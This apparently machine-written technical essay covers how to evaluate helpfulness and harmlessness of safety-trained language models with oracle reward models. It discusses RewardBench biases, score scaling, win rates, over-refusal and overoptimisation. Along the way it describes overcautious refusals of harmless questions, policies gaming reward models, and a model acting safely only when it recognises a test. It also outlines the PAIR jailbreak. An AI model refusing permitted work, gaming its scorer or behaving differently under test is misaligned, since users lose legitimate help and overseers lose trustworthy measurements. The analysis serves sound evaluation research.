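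The safety section has 740 items in five subsets. In four subsets, the better response is a refusal. In the other, taken from a test called XSTest, the better response is an answer, because the prompts contain alarming words but are harmless, as when someone asks how to kill a computer process. The table gives results for the first-round Beaver models (v1.0) and for an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa language model. A cost model gives higher scores to worse responses, so the Beaver cost figures make sense only with the sign flipped.

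| Subset (items) | Better response | Beaver cost | Beaver reward | OpenAssistant DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (100) | Refusal | 99.0 | 3.0 | 82.0 |
| Offensive requests (100) | Refusal | 100.0 | 28.0 | 99.0 |
| XSTest, should refuse (154) | Refusal | 99.4 | 15.6 | 76.6 |
| XSTest, should respond (250) | Answer | 35.2 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| Do Not Answer (136) | Refusal | 76.5 | 19.1 | 40.4 |
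| Published average | | 81.8 | 29.4 | 75.1 |
| Share of all 740 items passed | | 73.5 | 37.6 | 75.9 |

The last two rows should match, because Lambert and colleagues describe their section scores as averages weighted by the number of prompts. The published figures can be reproduced only by swapping the weights of the two XSTest subsets, with 250 for the prompts to refuse and 154 for the prompts to answer. The individual percentages fit the counts as listed, because 35.2 per cent is exactly 88 items out of 250 and no whole number out of 154 gives it. With the listed counts, the DeBERTa model passes more items than the Beaver cost model, which reverses their published order. An experimenter who chose a harm oracle by the published average would therefore have relied partly on this error.

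The separate subsets are more informative than either average. The Beaver cost model almost never gives a dangerous answer a lower cost than a refusal, which is the main requirement for a harm oracle. But on harmless prompts with alarming words, it gives the refusal the lower cost about two-thirds of the time. This isn't necessarily an error in judging harm, since both responses are harmless, but it lets a policy lower its average cost by refusing harmless requests.

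The Beaver reward model scores 3 per cent on dangerous requests, which is close to what its makers intended, since they trained it on helpfulness alone. That training doesn't explain its weakness on harmless questions, where it rates a refusal above a proper answer about one time in five.

The DeBERTa model's single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness more evenly, which is necessary when it is the only scorer. However, on Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a language model should decline, it scores the refusal higher only 40 per cent of the time. Harmlessness results based on its scores would differ depending on whether the test prompts were crudely offensive or more like those questions.

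Other popular scorers are worse. PairRM, the reward model that *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* used for both labelling and evaluation, ranks the refusal higher on only 1 of the 100 offensive requests and 9 of the 100 dangerous ones. This didn't matter in that paper, because PairRM's preferences defined the right answer, but PairRM could not stand in for people who care about harm.

High scores on the safety section are limited evidence that a reward model can judge harmlessness, because a refusal is easy to tell from a dangerous answer. Lambert and colleagues also ran the reward models on older test sets, including Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which people chose between two assistant answers. ArmoRM, the top reward model they tested, scores 92.2 on the safety section but agrees with only 58.8 per cent of Anthropic's harmlessness labels. The DeBERTa model agrees with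 56.4 per cent. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels, since disagreement among annotators keeps accuracy on such sets below about 60 to 70 per cent. But most policies in a safety experiment have had similar training and differ in degree, so their answers look more like Anthropic's pairs than like a refusal paired with a dangerous answer.

### Length, style and the wording of refusals

When an oracle's score rises with some surface feature, a training method that happens to increase that feature gets credit for it. Length is the best-known example. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench so that the better response is usually no longer than the worse one. One subset of ordinary chat prompts pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weaker model that have the same average length.

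On the easiest chat prompts, the Beaver reward model chose the better response 98 per cent of the time and the DeBERTa model 99 per cent. On the subset where both responses have equal length, their accuracy fell to 63.2 and 41.1 per cent. More than ten of the tested models exceed 90 per cent on that subset, so it isn't impossibly hard. The two models that wrote the answers also changed between the subsets, so length bias may not account for all of the 35-point and 58-point drops. Lambert and colleagues call for more detailed statistical tests. Still, the DeBERTa model did worse than chance when length could not help it, which makes it a poor choice for comparing policies whose answers differ in length.

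Polished writing can also mislead a scorer. Another group of RewardBench items pairs a correct answer with a well-written answer to a slightly different question. The Beaver reward model scored the correct answer higher in 10.4 per cent of these items, the DeBERTa model in 5.2 per cent and ArmoRM in 67.9 per cent. The first two results are too far below 50 per cent to come from guessing. Something about the wrong answers raises their scores, probably the fluency of text written by a strong language model. The mathematics results fit this explanation. When a person's reference solution was paired with a language model's faulty one, the Beaver reward model scored the correct solution higher 8.7 per cent of the time and the DeBERTa model 4.3 per cent.

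The DeBERTa model picked correct code over buggy code every time in Python but only 0.6 per cent of the time in C++. A model that understood programming could not produce both results, so this one must be reacting to some detail of how the snippets look. Few safety experiments score code, but their scorers can also reach a respectable average by being nearly always right on some subsets and nearly always wrong on others, when neither result reflects the quality the experimenter wants to measure.

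On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the Beaver cost model scored 162 refusals as the less harmful response, and the DeBERTa model rated 42 refusals as the better one. These counts measure the bias towards refusals, but we can't tell from them whether the alarming word in the prompt or the apologetic wording of the refusal causes it. An experimenter could find out by scoring several curt and apologetic wordings of the same refusal after prompts with and without the alarming word. If the wording changes the score much more than the prompt does, the oracle will reward a policy for its tone.

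### Ranking pairs and ranking policies

An experiment like Chen and colleagues' uses its oracle to rank policies, so the oracle needs to get the ranking right, which is different from judging single pairs accurately. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured both on 16,038 comparisons in which visitors to the website Chatbot Arena had voted between answers from 20 language models. They calculated how often each scorer agreed with the voters. They also ranked the 20 models by each scorer's choices and correlated that ranking with the voters' ranking (a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order).

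| Scorer | Agreement on single pairs | Correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 66.56% | 0.93 |
| Starling-RM-34B, a reward model | 62.92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Arena-Hard's instructions | 65.71% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AlpacaEval's instructions | 65.34% | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Arena-Hard's instructions | 67.33% | 0.97 |

A scorer that is wrong on a third of the pairs can still rank the models almost perfectly, because each model appears in about 1,600 comparisons and scattered errors cancel out. The Gemini judge and the Claude judge with AlpacaEval's instructions are nearly equal in accuracy, but the Gemini judge reproduces the voters' ranking much better. This is probably because the Claude judge's errors cluster on particular models, raising some and lowering others. Changing the Claude judge's instructions removed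 most of the problem but added only two points of accuracy.

These correlations probably overstate how well the scorers would judge safety experiments. The 20 models came from many developers and ranged from small open models to the best commercial systems of the time, so large differences in quality made them easier to rank. The policies in one experiment often share a starting model and differ only in the training method or the weighting. Frick and colleagues also removed conversations that an automatic filter had marked as potentially harmful. Their results therefore concern general preference, and a scorer's ability to rank policies by harmlessness needs a separate test.

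The researchers then asked which measurements of a reward model predict the quality of a policy trained with it. They chose nine reward models, most of them newer and strong on RewardBench, and sampled 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the answer it scored highest in each set became the preferred response in a pair with another of the 16. They trained nine policies on the resulting pairs with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days, collecting 12,190 votes.

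The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172 on the site's rating scale, which means the best would beat the worst about 56 per cent of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained starting model, which was rated 1178, but the differences were within the margin of error. Accuracy on single pairs predicted these ratings better than any other measure of agreement with the voters. The correlation between rankings of the 20 models, though high in the table, barely predicted the ratings. A reward model's standing on RewardBench was negatively correlated with them.

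An oracle used as a held-out scorer has to rank finished policies, so how well it ranks them is a more relevant test than its pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy matters more for the use Frick and colleagues tested, which was training, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers from the same model thousands of times.

The evidence is also modest. With nine policies, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The best predictor that Frick and colleagues report reaches 0.80, but they compared many measures across many kinds of prompt, so the best one will look better than it is. The negative result for RewardBench comes from reward models chosen partly for scoring well on it, so their scores vary little and a correlation would be hard to detect. The experiment does show that a high rank on RewardBench does not guarantee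 good training results. Lambert and colleagues had listed the connection between their RewardBench scores and training results as an open question.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompt predicted the trained policy's rating better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. The finding is useful for choosing any kind of oracle. A held-out scorer doesn't guide training, so nothing steers the policy towards the scorer's weak areas, but the policy may end up there anyway. For example, a method that makes a policy more cautious will produce more refusals to harmless questions, which the Beaver cost model scores least reliably.

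### Selecting an oracle

An experimenter should first check that an oracle's documentation identifies the version in use, who labelled its training data, what the labellers were told to count as harm, and which language models wrote the answers they labelled. The Beaver models are well documented. In 2023, 70 workers at one firm labelled text from Alpaca and its descendants. Current chat models write longer and more guarded answers than those models did, so the accuracies that Dai and colleagues measured may not hold for current models' answers.

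Documentation matters even more if the candidate was trained with DPO, because its scores depend partly on the model it started from, and not every developer names that model. When Lambert and colleagues left the starting model out of the calculation for 14 such models, scores on the safety section fell by 10 to 49 points. Using a similar but wrong starting model reduced results to about the level of guessing.

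An oracle that stands in for people should have learned from different annotators' labels than the policy did, which counts against using the Beaver models to score policies trained on BeaverTails. It is also better for the oracle to have a different base model from the policy, as Raychev and colleagues' trouble with a family of related judges suggests. Training overlap can also inflate an oracle's results on preference tests. UltraRM and PairRM, for example, do well on older tests whose training portions they had learned from.

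Even an oracle that does well on benchmarks needs testing on the kind of answers that the experiment will score. The experimenter takes a few hundred prompts from the test set, collects answers from two of the policies being compared, and has people mark which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. If the oracle agrees with people on about 74 per cent of 300 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points. The experimenter should calculate this accuracy separately for pairs in which both policies answer, pairs in which one refuses, and harmless prompts, because an average would hide the failures that RewardBench exposed.

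The experimenter should also count how many of the oracle's errors in this trial favour each policy. At 74 per cent accuracy, 300 pairs yield about 78 errors. If the oracle is unbiased and the policies are about equally good, each should benefit from roughly 39, give or take 4 or 5. A split of 50 to 28 would be unlikely to be chance, and would mean that the oracle's bias adds about seven percentage points to the favoured policy's win rate. The experimenter can then check what the 50 wrongly preferred answers have in common, such as greater length or a stock apology, and choose another oracle if necessary. The choice has to be final before the full results come in, because if several plausible oracles are available, one of them will usually rank the new method first.

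## Scoring the responses and comparing the policies

After choosing the oracle, the experimenter still has to choose the test prompts, how the policies generate answers, the scale of the scores and the statistic that summarises them. Each choice can change which policy ranks highest.

### Harmful and harmless prompts

Dai and colleagues judged both helpfulness and harmlessness on the same red-team prompts, which are requests meant to provoke harmful answers. In early experiments for *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), Wachi, Tran and colleagues found that GPT-4, their judge, rated two cautious policies as more helpful on such prompts than the researchers did. When a user asks for help with a crime, a judge has good reason to prefer a refusal, so a policy that refuses well is also rated as helpful. Wachi and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness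 on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on a separate set of 83 red-team prompts.

An oracle trained only on helpfulness, like the Beaver reward model, has the opposite fault because it would give a policy lower scores for correctly refusing red-team prompts. Separate prompt sets solve this too, because the reward model then scores only answers to harmless prompts, where a more helpful answer is better.

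The results from the harmless and harmful prompts should also stay separate, because a pooled average depends on the experimenter's mix of prompts as well as on the policy. If a new policy gains two points on harmless prompts and loses one on harmful ones, its pooled average rises by 0.5 points when half the prompts are harmful but falls by 0.4 points when four-fifths are.

### Generating the responses

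A policy's answers depend on its sampling temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) reports the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests that a policy answers, for several training methods at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. For the trained policies, the rate differed by less than five percentage points between the two temperatures. For best-of-n with 16 samples, it fell from 88.1 to 73.9 per cent on one set of prompts when the temperature rose. The rate was probably higher at 0.1 because the 16 samples were nearly identical, which left the reward model little to choose from. Comparing policies only at that temperature would make best-of-n look worse than it is.

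Every policy also needs the same limit on response length. Dai and colleagues trained the Beaver chat models in three rounds. One of these models refused to explain how to write a computer virus, then repeated the same few sentences about the law until the text broke off. A harm oracle would probably give this answer a low cost at any length, but a helpfulness oracle might score it differently at 100 words than at 500.

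Answers can differ in length even under a shared limit, so the average length belongs beside the scores. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) modified DPO by cutting the longer response in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. They then compared the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, which reports both a raw win rate and one corrected for length. For one version of Llama 3, ordinary DPO had the higher raw win rate (63.3 per cent against 58.2), but the modified method had the higher corrected rate (70.4 against 65.9), with answers a fifth shorter. The same reversal occurred with Gemma 2 as the starting model.

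Neither win rate is always the right one, since a longer answer may contain more that the user wants. But if the oracle is known to favour length, as tests on RewardBench suggest several popular reward models do, a raw gain that comes with longer answers needs a second comparison. The experimenter can compare the policies only on prompts where both wrote answers of similar length, and see whether the gain remains.

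Some policies write out their reasoning before they answer, so the experimenter has to decide which text to score. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to assess whether a request was safe before giving a final answer, and their helpfulness reward model scored only that answer. Few oracles have been trained to judge reasoning, and scoring it together with the answer could penalize a policy for naming a danger that it then avoided. If users can read the reasoning, however, it needs a separate check for harmful details.

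### Putting the scores on a common scale

Two oracles can differ greatly in how widely their scores spread, as well as in their zero points. To plot helpfulness and harmlessness together, the experimenter can measure each score from the starting model's average and divide by the spread of the starting model's scores. For a cost model, the sign also has to change, so that higher means better:

harmlessness = (m − C) / s

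C is the cost of a response, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the starting model's costs. Gao and colleagues also centred their scores on the starting policy, and they set the variance of their oracle's scores to one.

If the starting model has an average cost of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 3, a policy with an average cost of −3 has a harmlessness score of 1.5, so its answers are on average one and a half standard deviations better than the starting model's. m and s have to be the same for every policy, because standardising each policy by its own average would give every policy a score of zero.

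After recentring, zero on a cost model no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. In this example, the boundary moves to 0.5, and an answer that scores 0 on the new scale has a raw cost of 1.5, well inside the unsafe region. The experimenter should therefore count unsafe answers from the raw costs.

Rescaling also changes what a gap between two scores means. A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance of winning only if the scores are raw and the oracle is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. After the scores are divided by 3, a one-point lead equals three raw points, or a 95 per cent chance.

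Calibration is separate from accuracy. Doubling all of an oracle's scores would leave every ranking unchanged, but would raise the predicted chance that people prefer a response with a one-point lead from 73 to 88 per cent. To test calibration, the experimenter can take human-labelled pairs whose scores differ by about one point and count how often people chose the higher-scoring response. If they did so only 60 per cent of the time, the scores are too spread out, because 60 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by about 0.4 would correct the error for pairs with that one-point gap. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies in this way to match the oracle's probabilities.

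### Mean, unsafe share and win rate

The mean score is the most common summary, but it can hide the failures that a safety experiment is meant to find. Suppose policy A has a cost of −4 on 90 per cent of its responses and +6 on the other 10 per cent, while policy B has a cost of −2 on 98 per cent and +6 on 2 per cent. Policy A has the lower mean cost (−3.0 against −1.84), even though it gives responses with a cost of +6 five times as often.

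| Summary | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −3.00 | −1.84 | A |
| Responses with a cost above zero | 10% | 2% | B |
| Win rate (lower cost wins) | 90% | 10% | A |
| Cost that 95% of responses do not exceed | +6 | −2 | B |

A has the lower mean because its safe answers score two points better than B's, which outweighs its extra failures. The win rate favours A even more strongly. If we draw one answer at random from each policy, A's has the lower cost nine times out of ten. The win rate ignores the size of the difference, so a narrow win for A among safe answers counts as much as a loss where A's answer is dangerous.

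The mean gap of 1.16 points doesn't determine a win rate either. Putting 1.16 into the logistic function gives 76 per cent. Averaging the probability over all possible pairs of responses gives 80 per cent, and counting which response in each pair has the lower cost gives 90 per cent. Anyone reporting a win rate should compute it from pairs of responses and explain how.

B looks safer because it gives a fifth as many unsafe answers as A, but this depends on what a cost of −2 means. Part of the cost model's training treats σ(C) as the probability that annotators would mark a response unsafe. That probability is 1.8 per cent at a cost of −4 and 12 per cent at −2. If these probabilities were accurate, many of B's apparently safe answers would be unsafe. The expected unsafe share would then be 13.7 per cent for B and 11.6 per cent for A, which would reverse the order again.

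The probabilities may be inaccurate, because the cost model's training also includes a ranking term that affects how far apart the costs lie. A small human check would help to test them. If people read 100 of B's answers with a cost of −2 and mark about 12 as unsafe, counting only the costs above zero has badly underestimated B's failures. If they mark none or one, B is much safer than A, and A has a lower mean cost only because its safe answers lie further from the boundary.

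For a claim about harmlessness, the share of unsafe responses is usually the best main result, once such a check supports zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe scores. The mean score is a useful second figure because it can detect changes too small to move many responses across zero. But measuring rare failures takes many prompts. If a policy responds unsafely 2 per cent of the time, a test with 83 prompts would find no unsafe responses nearly one time in five. A test with 500 prompts would find about ten, and the difference between A and B would be clear.

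### Comparing families of policies

A training method usually has a setting that controls the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, so a comparison at a single setting may reflect the setting more than the method. Plotting results from several settings as a front, as Zhou and colleagues did for MODPO, avoids this problem.

SACPO, the method of Wachi and colleagues, trains a policy for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by one exponential factor for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, so in theory the result is the same whether the factors are applied together or one after the other, in either order. A coefficient in the harmlessness stage limits how far the policy can move from the helpful one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the starting model when both stages used DPO.

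| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness stage only | 79.2 | 49.0 |
| Both stages, coefficient 0.1 | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| Both stages, coefficient 0.05 | 72.2 | 69.7 |
| Both stages, coefficient 0.025 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Both stages, coefficient 0.01 | 62.7 | 79.3 |
| First-round Beaver policy | 59.6 | 69.2 |

As the coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.025, the policy becomes somewhat less helpful and much more harmless. Lowering it further to 0.01 reduces helpfulness by another six points without improving harmlessness, so that policy is not on the front. The Beaver policy isn't on it either, since three of the SACPO policies score higher on both measures.

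Wachi and colleagues report very small standard deviations for these win rates, only 0.1 points for the harmlessness figures of 80.5 and 79.3. They had GPT-4 evaluate each response three times, so the deviations measure how consistent the judge was, not how much the result depends on the prompts. A gap of 1.2 points on 83 prompts amounts to a single prompt, and a different set of 83 could easily move either win rate by four or five points. The lead over the Beaver policy is more convincing, at about 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness with a coefficient of 0.025. The other settings support it, but a larger test would still be useful.

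An oracle makes it easier to test on more prompts and removes the judge's inconsistency, but the experimenter still has to estimate how much the results vary between prompts. The best way is to subtract one policy's score from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of the mean difference.

Researchers often compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. This is a sensible way to compare settings within one training method, but Gao and colleagues found that it works poorly between methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in the oracle's score. The divergence of best-of-n grows slowly with n, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

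Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, also increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while others alter its behaviour a great deal but add little divergence. At equal KL, the front for best-of-n may lie further out than the one for reinforcement learning simply because best-of-n gains more reward per unit of divergence. That matters to someone who needs to stay close to the starting model, but not to a user who sees only the answers. The experimenter should therefore also compare the methods at their best settings, chosen on separate prompts, and report the KL divergence as an additional result.

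### How refusals distort both scores

Wachi and colleagues report that the second- and third-round Beaver policies often refused ordinary questions. When asked for some cool music from the 1920s, the second-round policy refused to give a list, citing copyright, while the third-round policy named jazz, blues and ragtime. They also print answers to three other ordinary questions, about a Bolivian sandwich, extinct bears, and scientists' religious beliefs. The second-round policy refused all three. The third-round policy refused to give the sandwich recipe and called the question about scientists too broad, but then discussed it anyway. Four examples are too few to estimate a refusal rate, but they support the claim much better for the second-round policy than for the third.

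A harm oracle can reward such refusals. Suppose a policy's answers to harmless prompts have an average cost of −3 and its refusals have a cost of −6. If it starts to refuse a tenth of the harmless prompts, its average cost on them falls by 0.3, although none of its earlier answers was harmful. Its helpfulness score would probably fall too, so the change would look like an ordinary trade of helpfulness for harmlessness, even though users would get fewer answers and be no safer.

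Correctly refusing harmful prompts can produce the same pattern. A policy that stops giving dangerous answers will have a lower average cost, but it will also get a lower helpfulness score from an oracle like the Beaver reward model. This real improvement can't be distinguished from the useless caution about 1920s music in a plot that pools all the prompts, because both move the policy in the same direction. Separating the prompt sets and counting the refusals in each makes the difference obvious.

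The instructions to an LLM judge can also mix helpfulness with harmlessness. Wachi and colleagues took most of their wording from Dai and colleagues. To assess harmlessness, they gave GPT-4 a list of 14 kinds of harm and added that any response already satisfying the list "has to try to bring more helpful information". A curt refusal could therefore lose to a more informative answer even if both were safe. This may suit a developer who wants useful refusals, but the result then reflects helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Janiak and colleagues measured the usefulness of refusals separately. Their measure, proactivity, is how often a policy that correctly refuses a harmful request also offers an ethical alternative.

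Ordinary prompts are often too easy to reveal over-refusal. On those that Janiak and colleagues used, the policies wrongly refused at most 2.2 per cent of the time at the lower temperature. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones are a harder test. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, and the dataset CoCoNot includes questions that a model should answer even though they look like ones it should refuse.

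Zhang and colleagues used CoCoNot to check whether safety training had made models refuse too much. The table gives some of their results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. SCoT is a rival method that trains a model to imitate written safety reasoning. WildGuardTest contains jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Policy | Harmful answers to direct requests (AdvBench) | Harmful answers to jailbreaks (WildGuardTest) | Harmless questions answered (CoCoNot) |
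|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.96% | 31.6% | 88.92% |
| With SCoT | 0.38% | 9.42% | 74.93% |
| With AlphaAlign | 0.00% | 6.38% | 91.29% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, SCoT clearly improved on the starting model on harmful prompts, but it also made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless questions, up from about a ninth (last column). Testing only harmful prompts would have missed this increase. AlphaAlign improved all three results. Its training penalises refusals of harmless prompts directly, which probably explains the difference.

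*AlphaAlign*'s results show reduced over-refusal only for the smaller models, although the paper presents it as a general advantage of the method. For the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmless questions answered fell from 96.31 to 93.14 per cent after AlphaAlign training, so wrong refusals nearly doubled, from 3.7 to 6.9 per cent.

Over-refusal can also depend on how far training goes. Janiak and colleagues kept the KL divergence of their reinforcement learning policy below 6 because they saw false refusals rise steeply above that value. A plot of mean cost against KL might still show the policy getting steadily safer. An experimenter who saves checkpoints should therefore test several of them for over-refusal, as well as the finished policy.

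### What single-turn scores leave out

Even a good oracle scores only the answers it receives, and in most safety experiments each answer is a reply to a single prompt. The scores are therefore weak evidence about attacks unlike those in the test. Janiak and colleagues measured false acceptance on prompts from the dataset used in training and from two other datasets. The table gives the rates at the lower temperature. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, and KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.

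| Policy | Same dataset as training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

KTO looks slightly safer than PPO on familiar prompts, but on DataAdvisor KTO accepts 37 per cent of the harmful requests and PPO accepts almost none. Someone concerned about new requests would therefore have ranked the two policies in the wrong order if they had tested only on prompts from the training dataset. An LLM judge produced these rates by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Another evaluator might give different rates, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a separate check, the judge agreed with people on 98.4 per cent of safety judgements.

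Deliberate attacks can make an even larger difference. The starting model in the table from Zhang and colleagues gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of direct requests from AdvBench. When they attacked it with PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies, the rate rose to 67.69 per cent on harmful questions from the same collection. A harm oracle that scored only the answers to the direct requests would have flagged almost none of them.

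An attacker can also try the same request many times. If a policy gives an unsafe answer 2 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts is 18 per cent. If it does so 10 per cent of the time, the chance is 65 per cent. An experimenter can't tell from an average over one answer per prompt whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few prompts, so one who is worried about persistent users needs to sample several answers to each prompt.

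In a long conversation, a user can ask for a dangerous procedure one innocent-looking step at a time, and every answer may have a cost below zero even if the steps together amount to instructions for a weapon. Scoring the whole conversation would take the combined steps into account, but an oracle trained on single exchanges may not score long conversations reliably.

A policy that can use tools may cause harm through its actions as well as its text. If it reports that it tidied a user's folder, the oracle would rate that sentence as low in harm whether the policy removed duplicates or deleted the only copy of someone's work. An evaluator would need a record of the policy's actions and their effects. Judges built for agents, such as those compared in *OSReward*, are better suited to assessing that record than a reward model for chat.

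Finally, a policy might behave differently when it recognises a test. Many red-team prompts are public and have a distinctive style, so a model could learn to be careful with them without being equally careful elsewhere. The oracle sees only the test answers, so it would give this model the same score as one that is careful everywhere. An experimenter could check for this by rewriting the test prompts to resemble requests from real users, keeping the harmful aim the same, and seeing whether the costs rise. Higher costs would suggest a difference but not prove it, since the new wording might also make the harm harder for the policy to spot.

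## Measuring gains when the policy is optimised against a related scorer

A policy trained against a reward model learns to give some responses that the reward model overrates. If the oracle overrates the same responses, its average score will rise by more than their quality does, even on prompts that it normally judges well. How much more depends on how far the two models' errors overlap.

### How shared errors inflate a gain

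Let T be the target quality of a response, P its score from the training reward model and O its score from the oracle. Each score is the target quality plus an error:

P = T + e

O = T + u

We measure T, e and u relative to their averages over responses to the same prompt, so each has a mean of zero before optimisation. We assume that all three are normally distributed and that both errors are independent of T.

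Best-of-n picks the response with the highest P and ignores everything else. Among responses with a given P, the average T lies on a straight line through zero with slope Cov(T, P)/Var(P). Var is the variance, which measures spread, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Since e has no connection with T, Cov(T, P) equals Var(T). The oracle's covariance with P has an extra term, Cov(e, u), for the errors that the two models share. Therefore:

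rise in T = rise in P × Var(T) / Var(P)

rise in O = rise in P × [Var(T) + Cov(e, u)] / Var(P)

Suppose T has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.5. P has a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-10 raises P by 1.88. Two-thirds of that rise is in T, a gain of 1.26.

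| Relation between the two errors | Rise in P | Rise in T | Rise in O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.63 |
| Identical (the oracle is the training reward model) | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.88 |

A correlation of 0.6 means that 0.3 of each error's variance comes from mistakes that both models make, such as a bonus for long answers, and the other 0.2 from mistakes specific to each model. The oracle then overstates the gain by 30 per cent. In general, the gain measured by the oracle is 1 + Cov(e, u)/Var(T) times the real gain, so the oracle's error affects the measured gain only through the part it shares with the training reward model's error.

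Independence therefore matters more than accuracy here. An oracle with an error variance of 0.5 picks the better of two responses about 80 per cent of the time, and one with a variance of 2 does so about 70 per cent of the time. If the less accurate oracle's errors are independent of the training reward model's, its score still rises by 1.26 on average, although measuring that rise with the same precision takes two to two and a half times as many prompts. If the more accurate oracle shares the training reward model's errors, its score would still rise by 1.63 on average, however many prompts were added.

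Shared errors can also make the oracle rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose a rival method uses a better training reward model, with an error variance of 0.3 and no errors in common with the oracle. Best-of-10 then raises both T and O by 1.35. The rival's answers are better (T rises by 1.35 against 1.26), but the oracle scores them much lower (O rises by 1.35 against 1.63).

The same ratios hold for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(P/β). If the scores are normally distributed, this raises the average of P by Var(P)/β, the average of T by Var(T)/β and the average of O by Cov(O, P)/β. The KL divergence is then Var(P)/(2β²), so the gain in P is proportional to its square root. Bai and colleagues found roughly this relation for much of their training, and they attribute it to the policy still being close to its starting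 point.

The calculation assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, that both scorers use the same scale as T, and, most importantly, that the relation between P and T stays the same however high P goes. A real reward model is trained on ordinary responses, and its errors may grow as the policy's responses become less like them. The normal model predicts that more optimisation always brings some real improvement, so it can't explain scores that rise and then fall.

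### Where the gold score turns down

Gao and colleagues prove the formula for T and draw the same conclusion from it, that simple noise alone cannot explain why their oracle's score fell. They treat the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Noise in the training reward model makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one. They think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

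To measure the fall, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the responses with the oracle that had labelled the proxies' training data. They set the KL penalty to zero in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the rise in the oracle's score, two formulas fit the results:

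Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults lower it.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where R is α²/4β, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. (One of the paper's captions mislabels α/2β as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R is β times that distance, and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

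Suppose, with made-up coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20 and falls back to zero by a divergence of 148. The proxy's score would rise steadily throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then ran best-of-60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new scores well. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

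Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly, so the oracle's score rose for longer and reached a higher peak with a larger proxy. More labels also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686 on unseen pairs, barely below the 0.693 of guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

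Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and oracle scores. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL. On that plot, reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between proxy and oracle scores but peaks at a higher oracle score.

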